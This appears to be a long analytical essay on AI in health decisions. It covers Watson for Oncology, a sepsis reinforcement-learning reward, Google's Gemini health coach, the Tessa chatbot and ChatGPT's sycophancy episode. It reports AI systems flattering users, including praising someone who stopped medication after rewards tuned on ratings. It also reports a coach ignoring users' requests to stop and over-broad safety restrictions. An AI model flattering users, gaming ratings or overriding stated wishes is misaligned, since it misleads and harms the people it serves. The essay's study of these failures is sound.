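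The paper gives reasons for ten of the panel's judgements. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel rejected the chemotherapy Watson recommended as too toxic at that age. For a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer, it rejected the hospital's palliative radiation because the patient "should receive chemotherapy". The other reasons include effectiveness and cost, but none of the ten is about what the patient wanted. The 70-year-old may have asked for palliative care, in which case the panel faulted the hospital for following the patient's wishes.

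Researchers usually tested Watson by measuring concordance, the rate at which its recommendations matched those of doctors. This measure has a general weakness, because software and doctors can agree on a treatment that the patient would refuse. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of Watson, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Concordance was generally lower for older patients and advanced disease. These patients often face the hardest choices between more time and more comfort, although differences in local practice and access to drugs also lowered concordance.

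Tupasela and Di Nucci report that South Korean hospitals that found concordance of around 40% showed little interest in adopting Watson. STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe recommendations. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that these arose in testing and did not reach actual patients (Advisory Board, 2018). In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business, Watson Health, to an investment firm.

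### A sepsis system that did optimise survival

The AI Clinician was a research system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from hospital records how much intravenous fluid to give, and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give its reward as +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Ignoring any discount for time, a policy under which patients survive with probability p has an expected reward of

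100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

so the policy with the highest reward is the one with the highest chance of survival. The reward is the same for a patient who goes home within a week and one who survives with permanent brain damage. Riachi and colleagues note that such a reward also leaves out the length of the hospital stay and the cost of treatment.

Survival is easier to defend as an objective in sepsis than in advanced cancer, because most people with sepsis want to live and few have views on their dose of a blood pressure drug. The objective is more likely to conflict with a patient's wishes over whether to have intensive care at all, which was not among the actions the AI Clinician could recommend.

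It was harder to tell whether the system's policy would save lives. The developers could not simply try it on patients, so they estimated its value from records of what doctors had done. The method gives more weight to records in which the doctors' decisions resemble the policy's. If the policy would choose a certain dose with probability 0.9 and doctors chose it with probability 0.3, that decision multiplies the record's weight by three. Five such decisions multiply it by 3⁵ = 243, so a handful of patients can dominate the estimate. The developers used a version that scales the weights to limit this, which introduces some bias.

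The developers also learned a policy for each of 500 ways of grouping patients' conditions. They kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit, a cautious estimate of its value. This is a sensible guard against choosing a policy that only looks best by chance, a risk the walking app also faced when it kept the best of 20 messages, but it does not show how patients would fare if the policy were used to treat them.

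Another sepsis system went wrong with a seemingly richer reward, which penalised high scores on a scale of organ failure as well as increases in the score. The system recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Critics explained that doctors had treated such patients aggressively, and that these patients' rewards were low because they were so ill. The records contained no similar patients who had gone untreated, so the system could not learn that withholding treatment might be worse.

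Riachi and colleagues describe a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ rates the patient's condition, s and s′ are the conditions before and after a decision, and γ is the discount on later rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the additions over a whole record cancel out to the final rating minus the first. A policy cannot then gain by passing through conditions that merely look good. The organ-failure reward did not have this form, so it could change the objective as well as speed up learning.

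### McDougall's argument and the replies

McDougall starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctors bring medical knowledge and patients bring their values, and fears that "doctor knows best" will return as "computer knows best". The best treatment may differ between two patients with the same tumour, because one wants as much time as possible and the other wants to avoid months of nausea. A system with one fixed ranking fails some patients, and it can also hide the value judgement behind the ranking, so that the list looks like the answer to a technical question.

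McDougall proposes "value-flexible" software, in which the individual patient's values determine the ranking. She argues that letting patients comment on a finished list is not enough, because they are then reacting to someone else's ranking. She thinks software that prompted doctors to ask about patients' values could improve on present practice, since doctors often fail to ask. Ezio Di Nucci criticised her argument as fear of technology, and she replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities as well as risks.

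Di Nucci's main reply, as he told DataEthics, is that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in decisions but not in evidence-based advice. Patients don't vote on the results of a clinical trial, and a doctor who consults Watson can still discuss every option with them.

The distinction works for a statement such as "A gives 24 months and B gives 20", but not for "A is recommended", because a recommendation already weighs one outcome against another. The reply is more convincing in a weaker form, that a list is no more paternalistic by itself than a bathroom scale, but a doctor is paternalistic if they impose the top option or withhold the others for the patient's good. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* therefore considers an informed doctor enough, without value-flexible software. But doctors could not fully explain Watson's ranking, because IBM had not disclosed how it scored the evidence.

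Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, concede that supporting a decision and making it lie on a continuum. They also distinguish between using software because it performs better than a doctor and using it because it saves resources. The second reason creates a problem for the claim that the system only advises, because a hospital that buys a recommender to save time will save very little if its doctors reconsider every list from the beginning.

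### How far doctors defer

The strength of the reply depends on what doctors do with advice. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a study of OncoDoc2, a guideline system for breast cancer. Hospital staff meetings made decisions that matched its recommendations in 72.9% of cases without the system and 93.4% with it. The increase suggests that advice can change many decisions even when a group of specialists makes them.

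Following a system's advice may be right. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* reports on another guideline system, used by tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan treatment. When the boards changed their decision after consulting it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases and no better in the rest. "Better" in such studies is a clinical judgement, so the new decision may not be better by the patient's own standards.

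In 2021 Maia Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a treatment, sometimes with a right or wrong recommendation from a machine-learning system. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' agreement with an expert panel compared with unaided choices. Wrong recommendations that came with a brief, easily understood explanation made the choices worse. The patients were fictional, and clinicians may be more careful with real ones.

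In a 2023 experiment, Myura Nagendran and colleagues, including developers of the AI Clinician, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for simulated sepsis patients. Seeing an AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses they chose, and adding an explanation did not increase the suggestion's influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations affected them, so asking doctors whether they feel influenced is a poor way to find out whether they are.

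Deference may also grow with use. Hofmann cites evidence that endoscopists became worse at assessing cancer after working with AI during colonoscopies, and a doctor who has lost a skill is less able to notice bad advice. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines how physicians should handle disagreement with an AI system. But a doctor who agrees with the software has no disagreement to resolve, even if both are wrong about what the patient wants.

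*Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* lists among Watson's advantages that it could help with patients' distrust of their doctors. Patients too may defer to its list if they think the computer is impartial, although the list reflects other doctors' preferences.

Together, these studies show that "it only advises" is a weak defence of a ranking with hidden values. They did not measure how often a ranking leads to treatment the patient would have refused. Researchers could measure this by asking patients for their priorities in advance and checking whether the treatment they received matched.

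### Putting the patient's values into the ranking

The most direct method is to ask the patient before ranking the treatments. The software would need her own quality weights, or simpler answers, such as how many months of life she would give up to avoid a side effect. For treatments A and B, it would need only her judgement of whether life on B is more than 1.2 times as good as life on A.

Suwanvecho and colleagues mention an existing tool, iCanDecide, that helps people with breast cancer explore treatments and records their preferences for the doctor. In a 2024 Cochrane review, Dawn Stacey and colleagues examined 209 studies of patient decision aids, which explain the options and often help people clarify what matters to them. They concluded that people who used these aids were probably more likely to make informed choices that matched their values. Most of the aids did not rank treatments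 by algorithm, so the result supports asking patients what matters to them more than it supports any particular way of turning their answers into a score.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 45 papers and found it unclear how an algorithm could take different people's preferences into account. The calculation is easy once the algorithm has a weight for how much each outcome matters to the patient, but it is hard to get those weights from a frightened person who has never experienced the treatments.

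Showing several rankings side by side asks less of her. For A and B, the display could look like this:

| Ranked by | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | A (24 months) | B (20 months) |
| Quality-adjusted survival | B (16.0 months) | A (14.4 months) |
| Chance of living 22 months | A (40%) | B (33%) |

The patient can see that the order depends on the question, which a single green box hides. Someone still has to supply the quality weights in the second row and decide which row goes at the top. Watson already had some of the information for this display. After a doctor selected a treatment, it showed the survival rate and how often adverse effects occurred. Showing these figures for all the options before ranking them would have been a small change to the software.

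### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Neither approach works for a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia and has left no instructions. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of this practice in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. The choices were mostly hypothetical, and the patients were well enough to state their own preferences for comparison.

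Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. If 75% of people with a patient's age and diagnosis say they would refuse a ventilator, predicting refusal for all of them would be right for that 75% and wrong for the other 25%. This would be more accurate than relatives' predictions are on average, if the accuracy carried over to real decisions. But a relative may know that a particular patient is in the 25%.

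In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a personal version, a language model trained on a person's past writing or choices. It might identify someone with unusual views, but what people write online or to friends may be a poor guide to what they would want when dying.

*AI knows best?* treats paternalism as one of the pitfalls of preference prediction. A predictor is meant to prevent paternalism by giving weight to a patient's likely wishes when she cannot express them. It could have the opposite effect if a busy hospital used it for patients who can still state their own wishes, or if doctors treated a group average as an individual patient's decision.

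### Language models as decision support

The newest decision-support tools produce text instead of ranking a fixed set of treatments. In 2025 the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI reported on AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and signals green, yellow or red. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than Watson's concordance figures, because the reviewers judged the quality of care instead of counting agreements with the software. The results do not show whether treatment matched patients' priorities.

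A language model could make value-flexible advice easier to provide. A doctor could write that a patient would give up four months to avoid severe nausea, and ask for the options with that in mind. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' simulator experiments showed that a written description can mislead a language model if it leaves out how much one thing matters relative to another. "She values her independence" leaves this out, so the doctor would still have to ask her how many months she would trade for it.

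## Language-model health coaches and assistants

Penda's clinicians could disregard a warning from AI Consult before the patient heard about it. A consumer health coach built on a language model writes to the user about walks, meals and sleep, often several times a day, with no clinician in between. Because users can write back, they expect an explanation to affect what the coach says next.

### Where the health goal enters

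Google's coach starts from goals the user supplies. *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, a Google help page from the test period, describes an opening conversation about the user's goals and difficulties, which leads to a workout plan. Users can change their goals later through another conversation. In *Hands on with Fitbit's personal health coach*, a post on Google's own blog, McHugh-Johnson (2025) describes starting with a long race and more sleep as her goals, then switching about a month later to strength training and heart rate variability, a measure used to judge recovery. After a brief chat, she had a new schedule and different comments on her data.

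The coach combines these goals with fitness and sleep readings, food and menstrual cycle logs, location, weather and any medical records the user shares (Google, 2026). It also saves details from conversations, such as an old injury or a favourite exercise, as Coach Notes and uses them in later advice.

The company's written instructions, which users rarely see, can also tell the model which activities deserve a comment.

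Suppose Ana replaces her walking app with a coach like this. In simplified terms, when she opens it at seven in the evening, the software gives the model a text containing the company's instructions, her goal of lower blood pressure, her 5,200 steps and some saved notes. If she types that a friend is coming to dinner, the model can take that into account, which her old app could not. Its responses on later evenings depend on what the software saved. It may have saved that she had a guest on Tuesday, which is no use on Friday, or that she never walks in the evening, which is false.

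Experts shape a model's advice before anyone uses it. In 2024 Justin Cosentino and colleagues at Google described a version of Gemini, the company's language model, that they had trained further to give advice on sleep and fitness. They worked with specialists on 857 case studies, and specialists also graded the model's answers. Its advice was about as good as the experts' on fitness but worse on sleep. Google's coach may differ from that research model. The company says it judges the coach on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, and that clinicians and sports scientists helped to develop it.

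An expert can tell whether advice on sleep is sound, but not whether a particular person wants it. For example, a coach might tell a user that her walks would be faster without her dog. A rater could pass this message on four of Google's five criteria, because it is probably accurate, safe, relevant to her pace, and personal in that it uses something she told the coach. The rater could not judge the fifth, helpfulness, without knowing why she goes for walks.

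### Google Health Coach in 2026

Google began testing the coach with the public in October 2025, under the Fitbit name. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* reports that more than 500,000 people tried it and sent over a million pieces of feedback. In Android Authority's *Fitbit's new health coach is worse than my mom*, an early user described a trip to Romania during which the coach messaged her after almost every walk, including one of 13 minutes. When she slept badly, it told her to turn off her screens and rest. She explained that travel and anxiety were to blame, and the coach seemed to accept this once, but it returned to the same advice after a few more walks or bad nights.

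On 7 May 2026, Google announced the general launch of its health coach at $9.99 a month in *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026), and said it wanted users to have more agency over their health. On its launch page, the company promised that people could change their details or goals in conversation and that the coach would "instantly adapt its future guidance".

The rollout ran from 19 to 26 May. A day later, Google published a long list of planned fixes, which Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* reproduces. The company promised shorter messages, less commentary on brief walks, and better recall of instructions such as "Stop mentioning…" and "I am no longer…". The last of these suggests that the coach had not been remembering such instructions reliably.

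By the end of June, TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* had reported complaints from Reddit users about the coach. One user walked a dog twice a day, and the coach asked why the pace was so slow. The user explained that the dog stops to sniff, and the coach said it understood, but it later asked whether the user could "ditch the dog" to speed up the walks. Another user reported similar advice about a toddler and turned the coach off.

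In July, according to Android Authority's *Google Health could finally fix its most annoying feature* (2026), users complained that the coach carried on as before when they voted its messages down or asked it to stop. Google's help page suggests one possible reason. When someone submits feedback on a conversation, trained reviewers may read it to improve the feature, but Google does not use conversations to train its models without separate consent. A downvote might therefore help Google improve a later version without helping the person who cast it.

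TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported on 15 August that version 5.06 of the app let subscribers hide the coach's comments, although some who had installed it could not find the option. Engadget's *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* explains that subscribers can keep the coach but replace its messages on the main screen with basic updates, silence its notifications, or turn it off altogether. Turning it off also removes the chat, which some people use to log meals or adapt a workout to an injury.

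This setting is more dependable than a request typed into the chat, because the app can enforce it without relying on the model to retain or interpret an instruction. But it is also much cruder, because users can choose only between full messages and no commentary. They cannot, for example, keep the sleep advice but exclude mentions of their dog.

BGR's *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* reports that an October patch addressed problems with the coach's memory, customisation and communication, but that some users were still dissatisfied. *Google Health 5.10 rolling out for Android, iOS* (Li, 2026) describes the version released in the week of 9 October as a smaller update with three new features. The coach's role is growing, and Engadget's *Google brings Health Guardian to the Fitbit Air and Edge* reports that it will soon base lifestyle recommendations for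 users of those devices on trends in blood pressure and insulin resistance. Users who can dismiss bad advice about walking pace may well act on bad advice about blood pressure.

### Telling the complaints apart

Only some of these stories involve a conflict between health and the user's wishes. In the dog story, the coach pursued a faster pace and the user wanted to walk the dog, so measuring pace better would not have helped. Like Ana's seven o'clock message, the suggestion alone did not override the user's wishes. The coach did override users' wishes when, as some reported, it kept giving a kind of advice after they had told it to stop.

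Other faults were factual errors. When Matt Evans, a TechRadar journalist, left his tracker off for a day, the coach described the day as one of full recovery with minimal movement, as if missing readings meant he had not moved. Evans wanted the coach to be accurate and did not dispute its priorities.

The coach's memory caused a related problem. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) reports that he once asked the coach whether he could take two supplements together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, it asked whether he was keeping to the routine. He found no way to see or correct what it remembered, and began to put his health questions to Google's general chatbot instead. The help page from the test period describes a screen for reviewing Coach Notes and deleting them all, so either Google had moved the screen or he had missed it. According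 to the same page, deleting a conversation leaves its notes in place. McHugh-Johnson had therefore misled readers of Google's own blog by telling them that they could delete a conversation to stop it informing the coach.

The most common complaint was that the messages were too long. People who wanted to see their sleep or steps got several paragraphs. Long messages burden users much as pump alarms do, and with a similar effect: the reviewer in Romania learned to ignore the coach altogether. Shorter messages would fix this without changing the health goals the coach promotes.

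TechRadar infers from the complaints that Google tuned the coach too strongly towards fitness. The dog and toddler stories fit that explanation, but others don't fit it well. One Reddit user said the coach suggested a day off every day, and the coach also constantly told the reviewer in Romania to rest. When Bhatia asked it to compare his nights, it told him he slept slightly better on days without a workout. Evans suggests instead that the coach overuses any context it gets because it has so little. That would explain the dog, the supplements and a minor cold that it kept mentioning to him. Without the coach's instructions or training data, both explanations are guesses.

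The evidence comes almost entirely from users' posts and reviewers' impressions in the trade press. Annoyed people are more likely to post, and nobody outside Google can say how common the failures were. Some users were content. Bhatia liked the short summaries, and BGR found others who considered the coach a minor flaw. The reports are good evidence that these failures happened to some people and that Google thought several worth fixing, but they don't show whether the coach improved anyone's health.

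### Tessa and the calorie deficit

A coach can also do harm by giving standard advice to the wrong person. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was preparing to close its helpline and was offering a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. In a trial published in 2022 by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 700 women at risk of an eating disorder either used Tessa or joined a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell somewhat more among the women who used Tessa.

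In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder herself, tried Tessa and published what it told her. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she used. These are textbook figures. By the traditional estimate, a pound of body fat stores about 3,500 calories, so

500 calories × 7 days = 3,500 calories ≈ 1 pound a week

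A doctor might give the same advice to a patient with obesity, but for someone recovering from anorexia, counting calories to reach a deficit can be part of the illness. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

The researchers had written Tessa's original replies in advance. Cass, the company running the chatbot, later added a feature that generated answers, according to the American public broadcaster NPR. NEDA said it had not approved the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The 2022 trial had tested the scripted version, so its results offered no assurance about the new one.

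Tessa answered a user's questions about losing weight rather than pushing weight loss on someone who had refused it. Refusing to answer would have gone against the user's stated preference, but it would still be easy to defend. An eating disorder can distort a person's judgement about food, which makes the paternalism soft in many cases, and people who come to an eating disorders charity are far more likely than others to have one. A constraint against giving calorie targets would have done Tessa's users little harm, because anyone who wanted one and could safely use it could have found it elsewhere.

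The same constraint would make a general coach less useful to many people. Google's users photograph their meals to log calories, and most of them have no eating disorder. The coach prompts people to mention health conditions when they start, but someone who hides an eating disorder from her family may also hide it from an app. Google's help page advises against using the coach for a serious disease, but this warning protects the company more than it protects such a user.

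### ChatGPT and the ratings of its users

General assistants face the same problem, but with no advance indication that a conversation is about health. In ChatGPT, it first appeared as excessive agreement with users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter people and endorse doubtful plans. In one widely reported exchange, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

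OpenAI's explanation, published on 2 May, describes a clear case of Goodhart's law. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to comparisons between users with and without the update, which had looked favourable.

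Google's users complained that their votes had no effect, while OpenAI gave users' votes too much influence. People rate a reply seconds after reading it, when praise for a bad decision still feels good, so their ratings can differ greatly from their considered preferences. Anthropic's later study of disempowering conversations also found that users tended to rate them well. Votes work better as instructions for the voter's own coach than as rewards for training a model that serves everyone.

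A chatbot that agrees too readily can injure its user. In 2025 Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months and arrived at hospital paranoid and hallucinating from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked a version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

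In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The same month, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

### Restrictions and protests

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take a break during long sessions, though they could ignore the reminders. It also said that ChatGPT should help people think through serious personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, instead of giving them an answer.

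In a four-week experiment with 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent, so lonely people may have used it more.

In September OpenAI went further and began to route some sensitive messages, such as those that seemed to show distress, to a model it considered more careful, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would say which model was replying if the user asked. Many subscribers, who had paid to choose a model, objected that OpenAI was treating adults as though they could not look after themselves. Some said that an emotional remark or a piece of fiction was enough to trigger the switch.

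Routing a user to a different model is an override in the strict sense, because it goes against the user's choice of model. It is soft paternalism if the user is in a crisis, but hard paternalism if the user is well and writing a sad story, even though the company intended only the soft kind.

On 14 October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the complaint. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had better tools and would relax the restrictions in most cases.

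Figures that OpenAI published later that month help to explain why any such policy will annoy so many people. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users:

at risk and flagged: 150 × 0.90 = 135

not at risk but flagged: 99,850 × 0.01 ≈ 999

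About 88% of the people the detector flags are not at risk. The detector's accuracy is invented for the example, but a real detector would face the same imbalance because so few people are at risk. OpenAI may still have been right to restrict, since many people would accept a switch that gives 999 people a duller reply and 135 a safer one. But the figures suggest that the response to a flag should be mild, because most people who receive it don't need it. A careful reply or a telephone number is easier to justify than a refusal to continue.

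Since then, OpenAI has tried to handle safety, tone and age separately. It reported in October 2025 that, in its own evaluations, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in several kinds of sensitive conversation. In November it added more personalities to choose from, which answered some of the complaints about coldness. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter limits to those who seemed to be under 18. Adults it misjudged could prove their age. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, despite objections from users who were attached to it.

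### Scoring replies for coercion and dependency

Developers' written rules already ask models to respect both wellbeing and autonomy, but a rule does not measure whether a reply has done so. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a system that scores possible replies before it sends one. Its formula is

U = A − D − 1.25C + 0.35S

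where A is how far the reply supports the user's autonomy, D is the risk that it encourages dependency, C is the risk that it is coercive, and S is how supportive it is. Four small trained models supply the scores, each from 1 to 5. The researchers chose the weights by hand and gave the largest to coercion.

Here are three hypothetical replies to Ana's message that she is staying in tonight, with invented scores:

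| Reply | A | D | C | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her heart can't wait for her social life | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −3.95 |
| She should check with the coach each evening before skipping a walk | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −4.10 |
| She should enjoy dinner, and can plan another walk whenever she likes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 |

The formula selects the reply most people would want from a friend. But it contains no term for health, so a reply would score the same on the ninetieth evening in a row as on the first. Some people pay a trainer to be hard on them, and the formula's fixed penalty on coercion would override the wishes of a user who has asked for a strict coach.

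The "care" in the method's name is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how vulnerable the user is, based on a written profile of their goals, boundaries and stresses. The system generates five replies to each message, one of them with less randomness when the care number is higher. It then uses the formula to choose among the five. The full design also limits each reply's estimated risk, and the limit depends on the care number.

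Manir and Oates wrote 2,000 artificial conversations from templates, covering problems such as constant requests for reassurance, overprotection and pressure through guilt. They compared the systems on 200 of these, which they had held back from training. A small language model trained on good example replies scored 0.16 on average. The full method scored 0.41, which was 0.07 higher than a model trained directly on preferences between replies.

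The gain of 0.25 is small on a scale that runs from −9.9 to 4.5. About four fifths of it came from lower coercion scores, which fell from 2.05 to 1.89, and supportiveness did not change. The care signal did not help by itself, since the replies it shaped scored −0.15, worse than the ordinary ones. Choosing among replies without the care-shaped one scored only 0.03, which is odd because picking the best of several replies should not do worse than always sending one of them. A small length penalty applied during selection might be part of the reason.

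A more basic problem is that the same four models chose the replies and graded them, so the average grade can rise through lucky errors alone, as with the walking app that kept the best of 20 messages. The researchers had only one person check the results, by comparing 24 pairs of replies. That person preferred the new method in 14 of them, and chance alone would produce at least 14 about 27% of the time. The researchers call this a pilot. The method is a plausible way to include autonomy in an objective, but they have not yet shown that users would notice the difference.

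### Giving way to a distressed user

Tessa caused trouble without coercing anyone, so low coercion scores would not have prevented it. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) studied how assistants respond when a distressed person asks for something that may not help. She wrote three short conversations and ran each one 100 times on each of three commercial models in March 2026, for 900 sessions in all. In every conversation, the user has had a terrible day and feels that people dismiss them for being thirty. The user's last message is a request for a luxury item, a famous partner or a way to lose weight, depending on the conversation.

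The weight-loss version is closest to a health coach's work. The user believes that people look down on them for being overweight, and is considering appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee recorded whether each reply steered the user away from the idea that changing their body would cure the distress, and whether it helped with or endorsed the plan; a reply could do both.

| Model | Redirected the user (of 100) | Helped with or endorsed the plan (of 100) |
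|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 96 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 96 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 90 | 100 |

Claude gave no guidance on drugs or surgery, referred the user to a doctor and asked what was causing the distress. GPT explained that losing weight would not bring self-worth, then gave calorie targets, meal plans and information on medication. Grok added cost estimates and told the user that people look down on excuses rather than weight.

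Lee calls one form of this double answer adaptive capitulation. The model agrees that the world is unfair to the user, then gives that unfairness as a reason to help with something it has just said won't work. She distinguishes this from flattery because the model states its disagreement. A distressed reader can easily keep the meal plan without taking in the disagreement.

She is equally clear that withholding all practical help treats the user's goal as illegitimate, even though a person who is upset may still have good reasons to lose weight. The scores of 100 show that GPT and Grok nearly always gave both kinds of answer where Claude gave one. They do not show that the two models did harm, since many doctors would discuss diet and medication with such a patient.

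The experiment has other limits. A hundred runs of one script nearly repeat the same test, so they are weak evidence of how the models treat different people. Lee did not ask the weight-loss question without first expressing distress, so her results cannot show whether the distress affected the models' answers. GPT might give the same meal plan to a user who showed no distress, and Claude might be just as reluctant.

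Lee proposes giving the smallest hint that leaves room for another view of the problem without disputing the user's goal. A reply might give the weight-loss information and ask what the user would like to have more energy for. This would avoid both a lecture and a refusal, and it resembles motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change. Lee has not tested the approach, and detecting when to use such a hint may be harder than writing one. For someone who only wanted to lose some weight, the question would be another unrequested comment from a coach.

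## Finding out what the user wants, and when to override it

To tell whether a comment is welcome, a coach needs some evidence of what its user wants. It can ask her, watch what she does, or estimate what she would want after thinking it over, and these methods often give different answers. Suppose Ana tells her coach on Sunday that she wants to walk every evening, but by Friday she has walked only once. Her stated preference is to walk and her revealed preference is to stay in, but her considered preference could be either. She may regret every missed walk, or she may have said on Sunday what she thought her doctor would like to hear.

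### Choices made on impulse

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied this problem for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. The platform tries to make the user better off, but it can observe only her behaviour, such as how long she stays. When the forward-looking side is in control, she stays only if it is worth her time. But some content tempts the impulsive side, and she then stays without considering whether it is worth her time.

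A toy version with invented numbers shows the effect. A fitness app adds a feed of short exercise videos. The first video is worth 5 to Ana because she learns a useful stretch, and each later one costs her 1 in lost sleep. After every video, she watches another on impulse with probability p, and otherwise stops. On average she watches 1/(1 − p) videos, so

net value = 5 − p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.5, Ana watches two videos and gains 4. If the designers make the feed more tempting and p rises to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 4. A platform that treats viewing time as evidence of what she wants will choose the second feed. If she can foresee the loss, her best plan is not to open the app, so the more tempting feed might eventually drive her away.

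The model shows how a designer with no commercial motive can still harm users by giving them more of what they choose. But the designer cannot identify which choices were impulsive from either the model or step data.

Asking people what they want has its own problems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, people are keener on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. They also divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. On one evening, Ana can want to lie down, aim to lower her blood pressure, think of herself as a loyal friend and value her independence. If the coach asks about only one of these layers, her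 sincere answer can mislead it about the others.

People who are unsure of their own preferences can sometimes benefit from a system that doesn't share them. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver choosing among three routes. The first is best for her and the third is worst, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. If a map program offers her only the first and third routes, she always picks the first, because the route that confuses her is gone. A program that used her true ranking would offer the first and second, and she would still choose wrongly 10% of the time.

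A health app could use this by offering two clearly different exercise plans instead of two similar ones. The benefit depends on the shortlist containing the user's favourite, since a driver who preferred the second route could not choose it if the shortlist left it out. Song and colleagues therefore also ask when a program leaves every type of user better off than choosing alone. In some cases, only a program that varies its shortlist at random can do this.

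### What users rate highly

Users rate a system after seeing what it has done, so their ratings might seem more reliable than their choices or answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ratings track people's control over their own lives, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

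The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. They call this disempowerment potential because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values or does next. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

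| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
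| The same, healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, software development | under 1% |

The 5% figure for health counts people who regularly ask what to do and follow the answer, whether or not this harms them. Sharma and colleagues point out that an ordinary visit to a doctor has disempowerment potential too. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her recovery from an operation and then follows the plan may be getting what she wants. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted and regretted it, returning to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers could find such regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so the true rate of regret is probably higher.

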